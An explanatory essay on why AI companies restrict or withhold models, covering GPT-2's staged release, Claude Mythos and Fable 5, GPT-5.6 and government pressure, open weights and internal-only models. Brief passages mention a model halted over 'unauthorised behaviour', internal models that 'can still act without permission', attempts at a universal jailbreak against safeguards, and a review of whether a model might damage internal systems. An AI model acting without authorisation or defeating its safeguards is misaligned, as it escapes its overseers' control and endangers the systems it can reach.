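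OpenAI wanted society to prepare for technology like Voice Engine. According to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, it urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers, called for policies to protect people's voices, and began showing the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. These demonstrations may have helped society prepare. A commentator for GZERO Media objected that a limited trial wasn't needed to understand the risks, since fraudsters had already imitated President Biden in automated phone calls and children's voices in calls to their parents. The American telecommunications regulator had also made AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal in February 2024, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*, a month before OpenAI showed Voice Engine to the public.

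## Why companies restrict or withhold general-purpose models

Developers can identify the likely abuse of a voice-cloning tool because it does only one thing. The effects of releasing a general-purpose language model are much harder to predict, since it can write a poem, a phishing email or a computer program. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2019 with GPT-2, and Anthropic and OpenAI faced it again in 2026 with models that can break into computer systems.

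### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI announced it in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) but withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails. It published a paper and a small version of the model, called the decision an experiment, and released larger versions as it watched for harm.

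| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Readers' credibility rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Cornell University researchers produced the ratings by asking people how credible they found news articles written by each version. The largest version scored 0.19 points higher than the second-largest, and OpenAI gave this small gain as one reason for publishing the full model.

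OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI had monitored public forums and seen people discuss misuse, but found no direct misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce their propaganda. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence in either direction, because a government propaganda office would not discuss its plans on a public forum, and until August people had only the two smaller versions to misuse.

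Some critics thought OpenAI wanted publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, titled his post about the delay *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Others thought the delay harmed research. Hugh Zhang, in the online magazine The Gradient, urged OpenAI to publish the model, arguing that people had learned to distrust pictures because they knew about Photoshop. OpenAI shared the larger versions with a few universities, but other researchers could not check its results or build detectors for the full model's text.

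OpenAI's delay kept a model of this size from the public for only about six months. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published one they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

By March 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models and had more to protect. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's size, training data or methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason. Anyone who paid could use GPT-4, but OpenAI kept secret how it was made, which protected its revenue whether or not it also improved safety.

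### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its test results, but did not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes that decision largely to the model's hacking skill. Working without human help in tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. Criminals can use that skill to attack software, although it also helps companies repair their products.

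Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

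Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of this, according to a footnote in the System Card. The System Card also rates the overall risk of catastrophe from the model as low. Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders a head start. In the announcement that Willison quotes, the company expected that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

Nine weeks later, Anthropic made a model of the same class generally available. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that pass requests on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards in Claude Mythos 5 and released it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. To release "both safely and quickly", Anthropic set the safeguards to err on the side of caution,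 and they took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside and internal attacks had not produced a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. In the same article, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks called the release partly "competitive, plain and simple". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly Anthropic went from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing the model.

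### Government pressure on GPT-5.6

The American government soon limited access more than Anthropic had. In June the Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Anthropic apologised to its customers and later restored access.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. It had planned a wide launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz (2026), and shared their names with officials. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects to making such limits the long-term default because they keep the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at carrying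 out whole attacks, and it did not reach the company's "Critical" level of danger.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions, and the model launched publicly on 9 July. OpenAI's Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve. The White House denied approving anything, since an executive order of 2 June bars compulsory licences for AI models, and said the companies alone decide when to release. That may be formally true, but a competitor had just lost its two best models to an export rule, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

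### The November pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays on 30 November 2026. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable AI models, until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

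Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it could wait longer if its security and safety work was not far enough along. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had built restricted computing systems to make its models' parameters harder to steal and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

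On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Sorting the reasons

Companies usually have more than one reason for holding back a model, and they have an incentive to announce the most flattering one. The table lists the main reasons and the behaviour to expect from a company acting on each.

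| Reason | Expected behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Limits target the dangerous ability and loosen as safeguards improve | Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards |
| Liability and government pressure | Limits follow a law, lawsuit or official request | GPT-5.6's first 13 days |
| Computing cost | Limits ease when there are enough servers or customers pay more | Fable 5's removal from subscriptions |
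| Protection against copying | The company hides its methods or blocks bulk collection of answers | GPT-4's missing details |
| Revenue and reputation | Timing follows rivals, and the company publicises its restraint | Disputed in most cases |

Companies seldom mention liability when they announce that they are restricting or withholding a model, but it must matter to their lawyers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says AI companies should answer for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that called a model dangerous and then sold it without safeguards would find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

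Limited computing capacity is easier to document as a reason for restricting access. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid plans for two weeks, then charged extra for it until it had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). OpenAI said it would at first offer the fastest version of GPT-5.6 Sol to only some customers while it added capacity.

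Companies also worry about distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Fable 5's classifiers screen for distillation attempts as well as dangerous requests. Blocking distillation serves safety because a distilled copy would lack the original's safeguards, but it would also make commercial sense for a company that didn't care about safety.

### Tests that separate the motives

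An observation helps to identify a motive only if the motives predict different things. Both a frightened company and a boastful one would announce that its model is dangerous, so the announcement alone reveals nothing. Four questions do better:

1. Does the company accept a loss it could have avoided? Concern for safety can explain this, and a wish for revenue can't, unless the company expects to earn the money back.
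2. Do outsiders confirm the danger? If they find little, the company was mistaken or exaggerating.
3. Does access follow ability to pay? If anyone with enough money can get in, the limit is probably about cost or revenue.
4. Does the limit fit the stated danger? A company worried about hacking should restrict hacking, and should not need to restrict help with poetry.

What OpenAI lost by withholding GPT-2 is almost no help in judging why it did so. In February 2019 it was a nonprofit with no product built on the model, so it gave up no sales by waiting. It lost the goodwill of some researchers and gained a great deal of attention. The terms of access are better evidence, because they did not depend on ability to pay. OpenAI gave partner universities early access for research and then published everything free. Outsiders confirmed that the text was convincing but not that people were misusing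 it. The restriction matched the danger fairly well, because OpenAI was worried about fluent text and released the most fluent version last.

On this evidence, OpenAI was probably sincere and overestimated the danger. It benefited from the publicity, but a company that wanted only publicity would not have needed nine months of monitoring and outside studies.

Anthropic accepted a cost with Mythos Preview, though its size is unclear. Its $100 million in credits, spread evenly over the first 50 or so organisations, would have been about $2 million each. But credits count at the sale price, and serving the model costs Anthropic less than that. The sales it gave up may also have been smaller than they seem. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Fable 5. Anthropic was short of capacity even in June, so it might not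 have been able to serve everyone in April.

The two models from June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are evidence that computing cost was not the real reason for restricting access. They are the same underlying model at the same price, so they should cost about the same to run. Anyone can buy the one with full safeguards, but only approved organisations can use the other. Computing cost cannot explain that difference in access, but the lifted safeguards can. Nor would a shortage of servers explain why Anthropic let its April partners use the model only for cybersecurity.

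Access to Mythos Preview depended more on the importance of an organisation's software than on its wealth. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, was a launch partner, while a rich hedge fund could not buy access in April. But many partners were large companies that Anthropic would like as customers, and some sell Claude through their own cloud services.

### Whether outsiders confirmed the danger of Mythos

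Withholding a model can also help a company's reputation, since "too dangerous to release" is good advertising. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden" with a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun called the reaction to Mythos "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results.

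The British government's AI Security Institute got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a "step up" over earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

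Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, gathered the public evidence in June and distinguished between finding flaws in software and exploiting known ones.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of the ability to exploit flaws and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had gone on general release without causing a catastrophe, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored alike, but Epoch AI says some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

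The evidence that Mythos Preview is better than other tools at finding flaws is mixed. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits, and people who spend far more on searching will find more flaws with any capable model. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outdid earlier tools.

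Results from one well-audited program can't show how the model performs on neglected software, and the favourable reports come from partners that Anthropic chose. Epoch AI concludes that the model made a clear jump in exploiting flaws, but that its gain in finding them on a fixed budget is uncertain. The jump in exploiting flaws is enough to support a restriction, because a criminal who can exploit flaws faster can use published ones that users have not yet repaired, without finding new ones. Epoch AI's conclusion only partly supports Anthropic's broader claim of a leap in both skills.

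The flaws that partners reported also make this case stronger than those of the voice and video generators, whose developers could point to few benefits from their delays. Each flaw that a company repaired before criminals had a comparable tool is a lasting benefit of the delay.

### What the November pause cost Anthropic

Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company is valued at about $1.3 trillion, so a rise of that size is worth around $90 billion, far more than a few weeks of delayed sales.

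The rise in Anthropic's share price does not show that the company paused in order to raise it. Investors may have been reacting to rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. They may also have taken the pause as a sign that the next models were very strong. Because the price rose, however, the pause is not a proven sacrifice.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that depends on reputation. When people take a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. On this account, a company can benefit from restraint and still be sincere about it, and the benefit leads other companies to adopt the same restraint. The weakness is that practices that impress recruits do not always reduce danger.

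He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had no choice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Six weeks is a small sacrifice by that standard, even if it is sincere.

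### The case for openness

People who want wider access to strong models make three main arguments.

One argument against restricting a model is that outsiders then have difficulty evaluating it. Epoch AI had to judge Mythos Preview from published scores and partners' reports, and GPT-2's critics had the same difficulty in 2019. Testers with special access can do some of this evaluation, but the company usually chooses them. Limiting access to a few testers, however, avoids giving criminals the same access, so the argument against restriction is strongest for models whose worst misuse would be mild, such as GPT-2.

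Restricting access also raises concerns about power. Glasswing began with some of the world's richest technology companies, and in June Anthropic expanded it to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Boehm argued that 200 organisations make little difference to the security of a whole industry, and that defenders can match attackers' speed only when everyone can check their own code. The government also had a say in who got GPT-5.6 first. Hospitals and small software companies could not join either group, though criminals attack them too.

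A developer that restricts a model has only a short lead over its competitors. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, 80 days after the Mythos announcement, it reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws and used about a third of the output tokens. Open-weight models take longer to catch up, trailing the best closed models on cyber tasks by an estimated six to seven months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Once they catch up, the safeguards on a closed model no longer keep its hacking ability from criminals.

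A short lead weakens the case for keeping a model closed indefinitely, but a temporary restriction can still be useful. Six months is long enough to fix a lot of software, if the right people have the model and use it. A short restriction also limits the harm to everyone else, who will get the ability soon anyway. Publishing a model's weights is a much bigger step than selling guarded access, because the developer can't undo it.

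### Why some companies give models away

Companies that publish weights have commercial motives too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out several in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). Meta does not rely on selling access to models for its income, so it loses little by giving them away. It can use the improvements that outside developers make to a free model, including ones that make it cheaper to run. It also avoids depending on a rival's closed technology, as its phone apps had depended on Apple's rules.

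Suppose a company earns 100 a year from advertising and could earn 2 by selling access to its model. If publishing the weights instead saves it 3 in development and computing, it gains 1. A competitor that earns 100 from selling access has to cut its prices to compete with the free model, which also benefits the first company. Publishing its own weights would ruin that competitor.

A company that trails the leaders also gives up less revenue by publishing its weights, because few customers would have paid for its model. It has more to lose once its models improve or it begins to sell them. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and gave safety as the reason. A company's claim that it publishes weights to promote freedom therefore deserves the same caution as a rival's claim that it withholds them because they are dangerous,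 since a company loses no sales by publishing weights it could not have sold.

### Models that stay inside the company

The most complete restriction is to use a model only inside the company. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

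Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but thieves can still steal it and the model can still act without permission. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. An internal model can also help build its successor, so the company's abilities keep growing while the public sees only older models.

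An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company had acted on this view before giving its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. It held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, the first time it had done so.

A company that withholds its best model decides alone what to do with it. It could sell the results, such as new medicines or software, without letting anyone else use the model, and outsiders would struggle to learn what the model could do. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". They come from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would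 require such access.
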